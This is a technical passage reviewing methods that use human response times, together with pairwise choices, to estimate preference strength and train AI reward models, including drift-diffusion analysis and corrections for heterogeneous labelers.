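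Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, also found that response times improved predictions. They applied the ratio E[Y]/E[T] to choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, using 100 choices from each person to fit the model and another 40 to test it. The model got 6% of the test choices wrong on average, fewer than a model fitted to choices alone. Including response times also changed the estimates of how much people discount later payments.

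Testing whether a method measures preference strength correctly is harder because nobody knows the true strength of anyone's preferences. In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using options with known values. In one dataset, people had learned how often each of six written characters won a reward. In the other, they had learned the cash value of colored squares. The values estimated from choice frequencies and mean response times rose almost linearly with the true values. For individuals, the method was more accurate than logistic regression with the colored squares, but not significantly more accurate with the characters.

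Their method needs some pairs on which people disagree, either with each other or with their own earlier choices. Most comparisons in large preference datasets have only one label, so a method for those datasets has to pool information across different pairs, which learning algorithms can do.

### When do times reveal which option is better?

The results so far rely on a model of how people decide. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked what researchers can infer from response times under much weaker assumptions.

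A majority vote doesn't measure how strongly people prefer each option. Suppose 60 labelers slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. A wins the vote, but B may be better on average. Similarly, one person whose tastes fluctuate can choose A more often but prefer B on average. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assuming that the noise in people's preferences is symmetric, and choices alone can't show whether that assumption is true.

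Response times can help because the 40 people with strong preferences should answer quickly. Let p be the share of labels for A. Let F_A(t) be the share of the A labels that people gave by time t, and F_B(t) the same for the B labels. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B on average if

$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

and strictly better if the inequality is also strict at some t. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler version: at every moment, at least as many people must have chosen A so far as have chosen B.

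The table shows two ways in which 100 labelers might split 60 to 40.

| Time elapsed | Steady pace: A labels | Steady pace: B labels | Early rush for B: A labels | Early rush for B: B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 12 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 seconds | 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 20 seconds | 42 | 32 | 45 | 35 |
| 40 seconds | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

With the steady pace, A leads at every time shown. If it also leads between those times, A is better on average, even though the people who chose B were slightly faster. Half of them had answered by 10 seconds, compared with 42% of those who chose A. With the early rush for B, the condition fails, so the 60–40 majority isn't enough to show which is better on average.

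The proof needs only one assumption about timing, that a larger difference in value on a given occasion produces a faster choice. Let V be that difference, positive when it favors A. Its average can be written as

$$E[V] = \int_0^\infty \big[\,P(V>u) - P(V<-u)\,\big]\,du$$

The A labels given up to time t come from occasions when V was above some level u, and the B labels from occasions when V was below −u. If A labels outnumber B labels at every moment, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either.

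The condition is not overly strict. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that a drift-diffusion model always produces data that satisfy it for the preferred option, whether the barriers are fixed or fall over time. Common forms of extra noise in response times don't change this, provided the noise is unrelated to the preference. The condition compares times on a single pair, so a pair that takes everyone longer to read causes no problem. A more serious worry is that the people who prefer B might be faster readers, because their speed would then look like a strong preference.

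If the noise is symmetric, a majority shows which option people prefer, and response times can also rank two options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose people choose A over C in 80 out of 100 comparisons, and B over C in 60 out of 100. If the fiftieth-fastest choice of A came sooner than the fiftieth-fastest choice of B, then people prefer A to B. The rule uses these times instead of averages because, with symmetric noise, they depend only on the typical difference in value and not on how widely people's reactions vary. It assumes that a given preference strength produces the same speed on both pairs, so differences in reading time between the pairs would affect the comparison.

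In *Time Will Tell* (2021), the published version of the work, this approach correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani then tested it on two datasets of choices between gambles. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices, compared with 60% and 59% for the best standard method. Its advantage disappeared when they added an assumption about the noise to predict how often people would choose each option. In both datasets, people made the same choices many times, which is unusual outside a laboratory.

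### Other reasons for a slow choice

A labeler may be slow because they are cautious, because the question seems important or because they are unsure. White and Kitchen (2022) discuss the general difficulty of inferring the cause of a response time, which they call the reverse-inference problem, and recommend models that use choices and times together.

Using both helps when labelers differ in caution. Suppose two labelers have the same preference, v = 1, but different barriers, a = 1 and a = 0.5. As shown earlier, their choices alone give score gaps (2av) of 2 and 1. The ratio E[Y]/E[T] gives v/a, which is 1 for the more cautious labeler and 2 for the other. The less cautious labeler's preference therefore looks weaker when judged by choices alone and stronger when judged by the ratio. Multiplying the two estimates cancels the barrier and leaves 2v², which is 2 for both labelers, so v =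 1.

This correction needs many labels from each person, and the non-decision time must first be subtracted from the response times. When Konovalov and Krajbich estimated each person's barrier and non-decision time separately, their estimates of preferences from times alone improved in three of the four cases. But the improvement excludes people for whom the model failed to give usable estimates, including 16 of 39 in the data on delayed payments.

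The value of the options also affects speed. In *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues had people choose between snacks, abstract images or sets of colored squares. Each person made 270 choices, always between two options of low, middling or high value. With the difference in value held constant, people chose faster between two high-value options than between two middling ones in all three experiments, and they tended to choose more accurately too. The standard drift-diffusion model predicts no difference.

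High stakes can instead slow people down. In some blocks, Shevlin and colleagues told people that the coming options would be valuable. This warning slowed high-value choices relative to middling ones, although the effect was clearly significant only for the images. A labeler might take longer over a question about medication than one about a film, even if the better answer is equally obvious in both.

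The greater accuracy partly supports using response times, since it suggests that people did find the high-value options easier to tell apart. But it doesn't fully explain their speed. Berlinghieri and colleagues found that people chose between the best options faster than the fitted model predicted, and that the discrepancy was larger for response times than for choices. A method that relies on speed would therefore tend to overstate how strongly people prefer one excellent answer to another. Comparing times only among pairs of similar overall quality would reduce the error.

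Even if none of these other causes were present, a single response time would be a noisy measure. Suppose a = 1 and a pair is either an exact tie or has a preference of strength 3. For an observed decision time T, the odds shift toward the strong preference by a factor of

$$\cosh(3)\,e^{-4.5\,T}$$

where cosh(3) is about 10. A decision time of 0.25, which is fast, favors the strong preference by only 3.3 to 1. Even an instant decision couldn't favor it by more than about 10 to 1, because random noise sometimes carries the evidence to a barrier very quickly. A slow decision can be far more conclusive. A time of 1 favors the tie by 9 to 1, and a time of 1.5 favors it by 85 to 1. A quick choice is thus only weak evidence of a strong preference, while a slow choice is good evidence of a weak one. This is why Konovalov and Krajbich relied on the slowest tenth of choices when they had only times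 to work with.

The slowest responses are also the most likely to have nothing to do with the options. Someone who answers the door in the middle of a comparison would look almost perfectly indifferent because of the delay. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn that very slow and very fast responses often come from people who aren't taking the task seriously, and that how researchers treat these outliers can change a study's conclusions.

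People may also take a long time because they are being careful. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that one researcher might take a slow answer to mean that the person was well informed, and another that they had no idea. The choices in their experiments typically took one to three seconds and involved a few numbers, which left little room for careful reasoning. A labeler who spends four minutes comparing two long answers might be torn between them, or might have spent three minutes finding an error that made the decision easy.

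## How can response times be used to train a reward model?

The drift-diffusion model implies that a labeler's net votes per unit of decision time equal their preference strength divided by their barrier. This holds for averages over many answers to the same question, but most pairs in a large preference dataset have only one label, so a training method has to use the relation without averaging repeated answers to each pair.

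Early researchers used response times partly to find out who was paying attention. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, asked 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised online workers to choose between two famous mathematicians, movies, musicians or places. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The students took about 2 seconds to choose between Gauss and l'Hôpital, and 89% chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59 to 41. Both groups were slower on pairs that divided opinion, and the link was stronger among the students.

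The online workers were faster, at 2.1 seconds per choice compared with 3.2, and their votes were closer to an even split. Wang and Zaman took this as a sign that the workers cared less about the task, although they may also have had more varied tastes. In Wang and Zaman's model, less engaged people choose more randomly, and their response times are shorter and more uniform. A quick answer can therefore reflect either a strong preference or a lack of interest in the task.

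Shvartsman and colleagues (2024) combined choices and response times using a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method that assumes similar options have similar values. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, their work estimates what people value but does not address which questions to ask next.

### Averaging, dividing and fitting a line

The method in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses its estimates to choose questions. It describes each option with a list of features and assumes that a person values the option at a weighted sum of those features, with weights that the method has to learn.

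In an invented example, snacks differ only in sweetness and saltiness, and one person answers each of three questions 20 times.

| How the first snack differs from the second | Votes, first to second | Total decision time | Net votes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeter by 1 | 18 to 2 | 16 s | 1.0 |
| Saltier by 1 | 12 to 8 | 20 s | 0.2 |
| Sweeter by 1 and saltier by 1 | 19 to 1 | 12.9 s | 1.4 |

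The program works in three steps:

1. For each question, it averages the choices, counted as +1 or −1, and separately averages the decision times.
2. It divides the first average by the second, which gives the last column of the table.
3. It fits a linear regression that predicts these ratios from the differences in features, giving more weight to questions with more answers.

No pair of weights fits all three rows exactly, since 1.0 and 0.2 add up to 1.2, not 1.4. The regression gives 1.07 for sweetness and 0.27 for saltiness, and the program can use these weights to rank snacks it never asked about. The regression estimates the person's weights divided by their barrier, which doesn't affect the ranking.

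The regression takes a single quick calculation. Fitting a full drift-diffusion model usually takes much longer, which is a problem for a system that has to pick its next question while someone waits.

### How much a timed answer is worth

We can measure the information in an answer by how much it reduces the variance of the estimated preference strength. For a choice alone, the information is a² times the variance of Y, as noted earlier. For a timed choice, it is the mean decision time, provided that many answers to the same question are collected. The table gives both values for a = 1. The last column is their ratio, the number of untimed labels that give as much information as one timed label.

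| Preference strength | Picks the better option | Information, choice alone | Information, choice and time | Untimed labels per timed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.001 | 0.25 | 186 |

In this calculation, recording response times never hurts, but on pairs that split 73 to 27 it helps only as much as collecting 18% more labels. The gains are huge only on pairs where almost everyone agrees. The benefit a developer could get from timing comparisons of AI answers therefore depends heavily on how lopsided those comparisons are.

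If each timed answer contributes the mean decision time, as in the fourth column, a set of them contributes the total decision time. A minute of deliberation is therefore worth the same whether the person spends it on one hard question or three easy ones. With choices alone, a minute spent on pairs of strength 3 is worth only 3% as much as one spent on near-ties.

The paper's theorem for several questions at once gives a weaker guarantee than this. Its error bound treats every question as if it were as uninformative as the one people answer fastest, so a single very easy question weakens the guarantee, though the estimate itself may still be accurate.

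### Finding the best option before time runs out

The "bandits" in the paper's title are problems in which a program learns by trying things and seeing what happens. Here the program has a fixed number of seconds of a person's time to identify the option that person values most. It divides the time into phases. In each phase, it presents the questions that best distinguish the remaining options, estimates the weights and drops the options with the lowest estimated values. The phases continue until one option is left.

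Choices are most informative for near-ties, so it seems sensible to concentrate on those pairs if the program learns only from choices. But people take longest to decide near-ties, and which pairs are near-ties isn't known in advance.

The researchers tested the method on data from three earlier experiments. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant's data and ran the search 300 times per person for each method and time budget.

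| Task in the original experiment | People | Options per person | Mean barrier | Mean non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two food gambles | 42 | 31–95 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Accepting or refusing a snack in place of a fixed one | 31 | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
| Choosing between two snacks | 39 | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

The paper plots how error rates vary across people but doesn't list averages. In all three tasks, the search picked the wrong option less often when it used times as well as choices. Concentrating on near-ties did worse than either method. Multiplying the choice-based estimate by the ratio, which cancels the barrier, worked less consistently. One difficulty is that a unanimous vote implies an infinite preference, so the calculation has to replace 100% with a slightly lower number.

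Surprisingly, the program did almost as well when it wasn't given the non-decision time and used the whole response time instead. A constant delay lowers every ratio but preserves their order, which is most of what matters for this search. With a = 1 and an extra 0.25 units of time, preferences of strength 1 and 3 come out as 0.75 and 1.71. A reward model must also capture how much stronger one preference is than another, and the second preference now looks 2.3 times as strong as the first instead of 3 times.

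### One label per pair

The ratio becomes unreliable when a question has been answered only a few times. As shown earlier, dividing each choice by its own decision time gives about 1.7 on average when the true value is 1. Developers who train reward models also usually work with an existing dataset, so they can't choose the questions, and they use neural networks instead of weighted sums.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a method for this situation. It uses a second model to predict the mean decision time for each pair. Let X be a pair of outputs, r(X) the reward gap between them and t(X) the predicted mean decision time, and set the barrier to 1. The average choice then equals the gap times the mean decision time, so an obvious way to train the reward model is to minimize

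$$\big(Y - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2$$

This works if the predicted times are right. If they are 10% too long, the learned gaps are about 9% too small, and more labels won't correct this error unless the predictions also improve.

Decision times are also hard to predict well. Individual times vary a lot, and the mean time has a complicated relationship with the features of the outputs even when the reward is a simple weighted sum of those features. Errors in the assumed non-decision time add to the difficulty.

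### Making two errors multiply

Sawarni and colleagues therefore add a correction that uses the recorded decision time, T, and a rough first estimate of the reward gap, r₀:

$$\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,r_0(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2$$

If the predicted times are too long, people will on average answer sooner than predicted, so T − t(X) will tend to be negative. The new term compensates for this.

To see how well it compensates, write r\* and t\* for the true gap and the true mean decision time. Suppose the predicted time is t\* + δ and the rough gap is r\* + ε. The average of Y is r\*t\* and the average of T is t\*. If the reward model is flexible enough to fit each pair, it will learn the gap that makes the average of the expression inside the brackets zero:

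$$r = \frac{r^*t^* + \delta\,(r^*+\varepsilon)}{t^*+\delta} = r^* + \frac{\delta\,\varepsilon}{t^*+\delta}$$

The two errors affect the learned gap only through their product, so if either one is zero, the learned gap is exactly right. Suppose the true gap is 2, which makes the mean decision time 0.48. If the predicted times are 10% too long, the model learns a gap of 1.82 with the plain loss. With the correction, the same predictions and a rough gap that is 20% too low, it learns 1.96. Small errors in the preliminary estimates have no first-order effect on the final one, a property statisticians call Neyman orthogonality.

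Training has two stages:

1. The developer trains a rough reward model on the choices alone, with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. They also train a model to predict decision times, or calculate the predictions from the rough reward gap as tanh(r₀)/r₀.
2. The developer holds these estimates fixed and trains the final reward model with the corrected loss.

Ideally, the two stages use different labels, because a model's predictions look more accurate on its training data than they would on new data. Splitting the data in half solves this but leaves fewer labels for each stage. Cross-fitting then swaps the halves so that every label is used in both stages.

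The preliminary estimates can be fairly poor. For weighted-sum rewards, it is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(-1/4), where n is the number of labels. Their product then shrinks faster than n^(-1/2), so it becomes negligible next to ordinary sampling error. If the barrier is unknown, a variant of the loss learns the reward divided by the barrier.

Sawarni and colleagues also state that an error in the assumed non-decision time has only a second-order effect, but the calculation above suggests otherwise. The correction compares predicted times with recorded ones. If the assumed non-decision time is too short by c, the recorded decision times are all too long by c, and so are the predictions trained on them. The difference between them therefore averages zero and does not correct the error. The model then learns a gap of r\*t\*/(t\* + c), the same distortion as in the example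 with gaps of 0.75 and 1.71. Comparisons of long AI answers are especially prone to this problem because reading takes up much of the response time and is hard to measure separately.

### How errors grow with reward size

Sawarni and colleagues give theoretical results for large reward gaps. For weighted-sum rewards, the variance of the estimates can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards if the model learns from choices alone, but only about linearly if it uses the corrected loss.

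If every pair has the same preference strength, R, the variance is proportional to cosh²(R) for choices alone and to R/tanh(R) for the corrected loss. Doubling the rewards so that R goes from 3 to 6 raises cosh²(R) from about 101 to about 40,700, but raises R/tanh(R) only from about 3 to about 6.

When a reward model is trained on choices alone, the variance should grow more slowly than this on real datasets, because they usually contain some near-ties. If preference strengths are spread evenly between 0 and R, that variance grows roughly with the cube of R instead of exponentially. The corrected loss still has a large advantage, because its variance grows only a little faster than R under the same assumption.

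Sawarni and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, the true reward was a weighted sum of 5 or 10 features. The error from training on choices alone grew rapidly as the rewards got larger, and the corrected loss consistently had the lowest error. In the second, the true reward was a randomly generated neural network. The table shows results for a version of this experiment with 2,000 pairs and an unknown barrier. Regret is the reward lost by taking the option the trained model scores higher when the other is better.

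| Measure and barrier | Choices alone | Plain loss with times | Corrected loss with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, a = 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Squared error, a = 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Squared error, a = 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Regret, a = 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Regret, a = 1.5 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| Regret, a = 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Using response times reduced regret by 14% to 20% across the eleven barrier heights tested. The plain loss did nearly as well as the corrected one, and slightly better at two heights, so most of the improvement came from using the times rather than from the correction. The correction made more difference to squared error, which measures whether the gaps have the right size.

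The third setting used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples of AI-generated images and the prompts used to generate them. The corrected loss again had the lowest squared error and regret.

### A loss that needs no predicted times

Echenique and colleagues offer a simpler way to handle one label per pair. Let g(X) be the reward model's estimate of the ratio of expected choice to expected time. Training minimizes the average of

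$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\,g(X)^2 - Y\,g(X)$$

For repeated answers to a single question, the minimum is at the sum of the choices divided by the sum of the times, the same ratio as in the snack example. With one label per pair, the model effectively pools similar pairs, so training doesn't require averaging the answers first or predicting response times.

Each label changes the estimate in proportion to Y − T·g(X). Suppose the current estimate is g = 1 and the labeler picks the output that the model scores higher. If they take 0.3 units of time, the result is +0.7 and the estimate rises. If they take 1.5 units, the result is −0.5 and the estimate falls, even though the choice matched the model's prediction.

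If the standard drift-diffusion model is exactly right and the barrier is known, minimizing this loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which has the lowest variance that a well-behaved method can achieve with many labels. The loss in Sawarni and colleagues can't have a lower variance under those conditions. For a weighted-sum reward with half the pairs at strength 0.5 and half at strength 3, their formula gives a variance about 17% higher than that of maximum likelihood. Echenique and colleagues did not compare the two losses on data.

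Their loss also works under some departures from the standard model. If the starting point varies at random but averages zero, the ratio still equals drift divided by barrier. A labeler whose left and right leanings average out across comparisons therefore causes no bias, but one who always leans toward the longer answer does. The loss can also fit a race model, as long as g can represent that model's ratio. But a wrong non-decision time does bias the estimate, because extra time in T lowers it.

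### Simulated answers and recorded ones

The first two methods were both tested on simulated answers, not answers from people, which weakens their results. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* fitted a model of each participant to real data, then used those models to generate every choice and response time in its tests. The test data therefore had to follow the drift-diffusion process that the method assumes.

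The same is true of every experiment in Sawarni and colleagues. In the Pick-a-Pic experiment, PickScore, an existing image-scoring model, supplied the "true" rewards, and a simulated drift-diffusion process turned the differences between its scores into choices and times. The experiment did not use the real people's choices that Pick-a-Pic contains.

Simulation was a reasonable way to start, because a search program may select questions that no participant answered, and researchers can measure errors in the estimated reward only if they know the true reward. The simulations show that the methods work with limited data when their assumptions hold, but not whether real response times carry as much information as simulated ones.

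The simulations also left out the effect of where people look. Two of the three food experiments had tracked participants' eyes, and earlier models of those data let the drift change with gaze, but the simulated participants had a constant drift. A test on recorded answers looks feasible for the yes-or-no snack task, since each person had compared all 17 snacks with the same reference about ten times.

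Ignoring interruptions, for example, could distort the estimate considerably. Suppose a = 1, the preference strength is 1 and one label in a hundred includes an extra 50 units of time because the annotator left the desk. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.60, while an estimate from choices alone doesn't change. Developers can reduce this problem by capping long response times, but they have to choose the cap.

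Careless clicking has a different effect. If half of the labels are random clicks that take 0.2 units of time, the estimated preference strength is 0.40 from choices alone and 0.79 from the ratio. The ratio does better here because quick random clicks add little to the total time. So these methods could do better or worse on real data than in the simulations, depending on what is wrong with the data. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* acknowledges that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies, and suggests using eye tracking to filter them.

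Echenique and colleagues did use recorded answers, which came from the 100 people in the delayed-payment test described earlier. The average error rate on new choices was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without them, or about 2.5 mistakes in 40 choices instead of 3. A race model fitted to the same data had an error rate of 12.2%. Including response times also raised the estimated patience of almost 90% of the people.

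The improvement is modest compared with the gains in the simulations, although the number of correct predictions doesn't capture everything response times show about preference strength. The model also seems to fit the response times poorly. About 95% of the recorded times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, but only about 80% would if the drift-diffusion model were correct. Real times apparently varied less than the model predicted. One possible reason is that the model left out non-decision time, which lengthens every response without making response times more variable.

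## What do response times add when labelers disagree?

The training methods described so far treat a split vote as noise around preferences that everyone shares. Sawarni and colleagues, for example, derive every choice and response time from a single reward function. If labelers have different tastes, a reward model trained on their pooled choices can give a higher score to the option that people value less on average.

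*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer to see something else. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little but badly hurts the students who need the money.

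### How a weak majority outvotes a strong minority

Suppose answer A mentions the grant, answer B doesn't, and everyone has a barrier of a = 1. The numbers are invented.

| Labelers | Drift toward A | Share choosing A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the group | −0.5 | 27% | 0.92 |
| 30% of the group | +2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Everyone | +0.25 on average | 48% | 0.79 |

The average preference favors A, but only 48% of the labels do, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores B 0.07 higher than A. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but each person gets only one vote. Someone with a drift of 2 already chooses A 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would hardly change their votes.

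Collecting more labels doesn't help, because a population in which everyone had a drift of −0.03 would split its votes in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average preference from pooled choices alone.

Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time also fails here. It gives −0.04, because the ratio weights each person's drift by the time they take. The majority makes up 70% of the people but gets 82% of the weight because it decides slowly. The test by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, which checks whether one option leads at every moment, is inconclusive because A leads by more than two to one among the very fastest answers and B overtakes it later. A developer would learn from the test not to trust the majority, but wouldn't learn which answer is better on average.

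Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks more than two options by Borda count, which is the chance that a random labeler prefers an option to a random alternative. This can favor options that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the highest Borda count despite having the lowest average value.

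Borda count also depends on which options people compared. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value this can lose. They assume each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and each person makes one choice. With a = 1, their result implies that every method based on choices alone has cases in which the best option is worth at least 1.3 times as much on average as what the method picks.

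### Asking the same person again

Repeated answers from the same labeler can separate lasting disagreement from passing noise without response times. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this, and also proves that anonymous two-way choices can't separate them. Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two labels from the same person allows a partial correction.

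Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats a full correction takes. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value that the ranking has to detect. But in the Pell Grant example, one of their methods would need five answers per person to give the average the right sign, however many people took part.

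Five answers on the same pair is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's early data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Their calculation also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but a labeler who sees the same pair again may remember the first answer.

### Weighting each choice by its decision time

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the average preference from one timed answer per person. The method multiplies each choice (+1 for A and −1 for B) by a weight that depends on how long it took, then averages the results.

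The weight has to satisfy

$$E[\,Y\,w(T)\,] = v \quad \text{for every drift } v$$

In the drift-diffusion model with no head start, a person's choice and decision time are independent for a given drift. The average of choice times weight is therefore tanh(av) times the average weight. For this to equal the drift v, the average weight must be v/tanh(av). Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth function of time has this average for every drift. It is close to a/T − 1/a for fast decisions and falls rapidly toward zero for slow ones. The table compares weighting choices by this function with dividing each choice by its time, for a = 1.

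| Decision time | Correct weight | Weight from dividing by time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

In the Pell Grant example, the majority's average net vote for A is −0.46 and its average weight is 1.08, which gives −0.5. The minority's figures are +0.96 and 2.07, which give +2. Averaging over the whole group gives +0.25, the right answer. (Dividing each choice by its own time also happens to give about 0.25 here, but only by luck. As noted earlier, it gives 1.7 when everyone's preference strength is 1.)

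One answer per person is enough because each weighted choice is correct on average for the person who gave it, whatever their drift. Any single weighted choice may be far off, but the errors cancel across people, and the calculation doesn't require knowing who gave which answer. Choices alone can't give an estimate that is correct on average for every drift. If a choice of A counts as +k and a choice of B as −k, a person's average is k·tanh(av), which never exceeds k however strong the preference.

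Weighting the choices adds random error. In the example, the standard deviation of a single weighted choice is about 2.2, so a developer would need roughly 300 labels on the pair for the estimate of 0.25 to be twice its standard error. For datasets with one label per pair, Echenique and colleagues extend the method to pool different pairs. They describe each option with a list of features, treat every weighted choice as a noisy measurement of preference strength, and fit an ordinary linear regression. They leave the use of these measurements in full AI training to future work.

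### Finding the barrier from the fastest answers

The weight depends on the barrier, which nobody observes directly but which can be inferred from the fastest answers. Evidence reaches a distant barrier very quickly only if noise happens to push it there. How rarely that happens depends mainly on the distance to the barrier and much less on the strength of the preference.

Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λT) over all answers, where λ is a large number that makes the term negligible for all but the fastest. If L(λ) is this average, their estimate of the barrier is

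$$\hat a = \frac{\log L(\lambda) - \log L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

Using two values of λ cancels most of the error that preference strength causes. In the Pell Grant example, the true barrier is 1. With λ = 50 and unlimited data, the single-value estimate, −log L(λ)/√(2λ), gives 0.88, and the two-value formula gives 0.99. But the two-value formula uses L(200), which depends mostly on decision times below about 0.07, and fewer than one answer in a thousand would be that fast. The estimate therefore needs a lot of data and is very sensitive to anything unusual about the quickest answers.

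### Simulated labelers and real payment choices

Echenique and colleagues first tested the method on simulated labelers with a barrier of 1.25 and an average drift of 0.25. In one test, the drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75. The choice-only estimate stopped improving as the number of labels grew from 1,000 to a million, even though it used the true barrier. The timed estimate kept improving and did only moderately worse than a version that used the true barrier. Tests with four features, four distributions of tastes and up to 10 million labels showed the same pattern.

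These simulations show that the correction works when the model is right, but the error it corrected was small. With evenly spread drifts, the choice-only estimate settles at about 0.22 instead of 0.25. Unlike in the Pell Grant example, the estimate has the right sign, so a developer choosing between the two options would have made the same decision with or without the correction.

In the test with real people, each choice was between a smaller amount today, from $0.50 to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of a day to a year. Echenique and colleagues' 2025 paper had fitted the same data one person at a time, which avoids the problem of disagreement but needs many answers from each person. The new test pooled 13,793 choices by 98 people and drew samples of up to 5,000, ignoring who had made each choice. The aim was to estimate how people on average trade money against delay.

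The researchers scored the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. The timed estimate reached about 0.998 in the largest samples, while the choice-only estimate leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The timed estimate was therefore off by about 3.6 degrees, nearly half the choice-only estimate's 6.5 or so, though both errors were small.

The target is also questionable. The researchers built it by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the results. Each fit estimates drift times twice the barrier, so more cautious people count for more in the target than they should. The researchers also used the recorded response times without subtracting non-decision time. The result is encouraging evidence that response times help with pooled data, but it doesn't show that the method recovers the true average preference.

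### When fast labelers simply decide faster

The most worrying assumption, when applied to real labelers, is that they all have the same barrier. Echenique and colleagues prove that if barriers differ, their barrier estimate approaches the lowest one in the group as the amount of data grows.

This can produce an estimated preference when the true average is zero. Suppose half of the labelers prefer A with strength 1 and have a barrier of 1, while the other half prefer B with strength 1 and have a barrier of 0.5. The estimated barrier approaches 0.5, so the method correctly estimates the preference of the labelers who prefer B at −1. But it treats the decisions of those who prefer A as slow and estimates their preference at only +0.12. The estimated average is therefore −0.44, a clear preference for B.

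Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate barrier for each observable group, such as people who did the same type of task or used the same interface. This would also work for labelers who had different time limits. Separate estimates can't correct for differences in caution within a group, because one anonymous answer per person doesn't reveal them. The error should be small if people in each group have similar barriers.

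Non-decision time causes a different error. If a decision takes 0.1 units of time and the recorded response time includes another 0.25 for reading, the decision's weight falls from 9 to 1.9. When the extra time is the same for everyone, the researchers can estimate it by using three values of λ instead of two, then subtract it. They don't have a solution for delays that vary at random between people.

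Reading time varies when people compare long AI answers. To account for this, Echenique and colleagues propose adding a feature for length to the regression, so that length affects the drift. This looks like a poor substitute for subtracting reading time, because the feature pushes the drift toward one of the two answers, while having more to read delays the choice of either.

Careless clicks could do even more damage, because the method gives the fastest answers the most weight. At a = 1, an answer with an apparent decision time of 0.05 has a weight of 19. In the Pell Grant example, if 2% of the labels were careless clicks on B at that speed, they would change the average from +0.25 to −0.14, even with the correct barrier. They would also distort the barrier estimate. The ratio of mean choice to mean time is much less sensitive to them. A developer could discard very fast answers, but that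 would also remove genuine ones that the method relies on.

### Comparing strengths between people

Even with perfect timing data, a drift of 2 may not mean the same thing for two different people. The drift-diffusion model sets the size of the noise to 1 for everyone. If someone's noise, drift and barrier were all twice as large, their choices and times would be the same. Response times therefore measure how strong a preference is relative to the noise in that person's thinking. An expert who sees the difference between two answers clearly may seem to care more than a novice who would benefit more from the better answer.

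In the Pell Grant example, suppose the minority's drift of 2 is worth only 1 on the majority's scale. The average preference becomes −0.05, and B wins. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about choices, with an example where tripling one group's scale reverses which option has the higher average value. Choice data can't show which scale is right, so whoever does the averaging has to decide.

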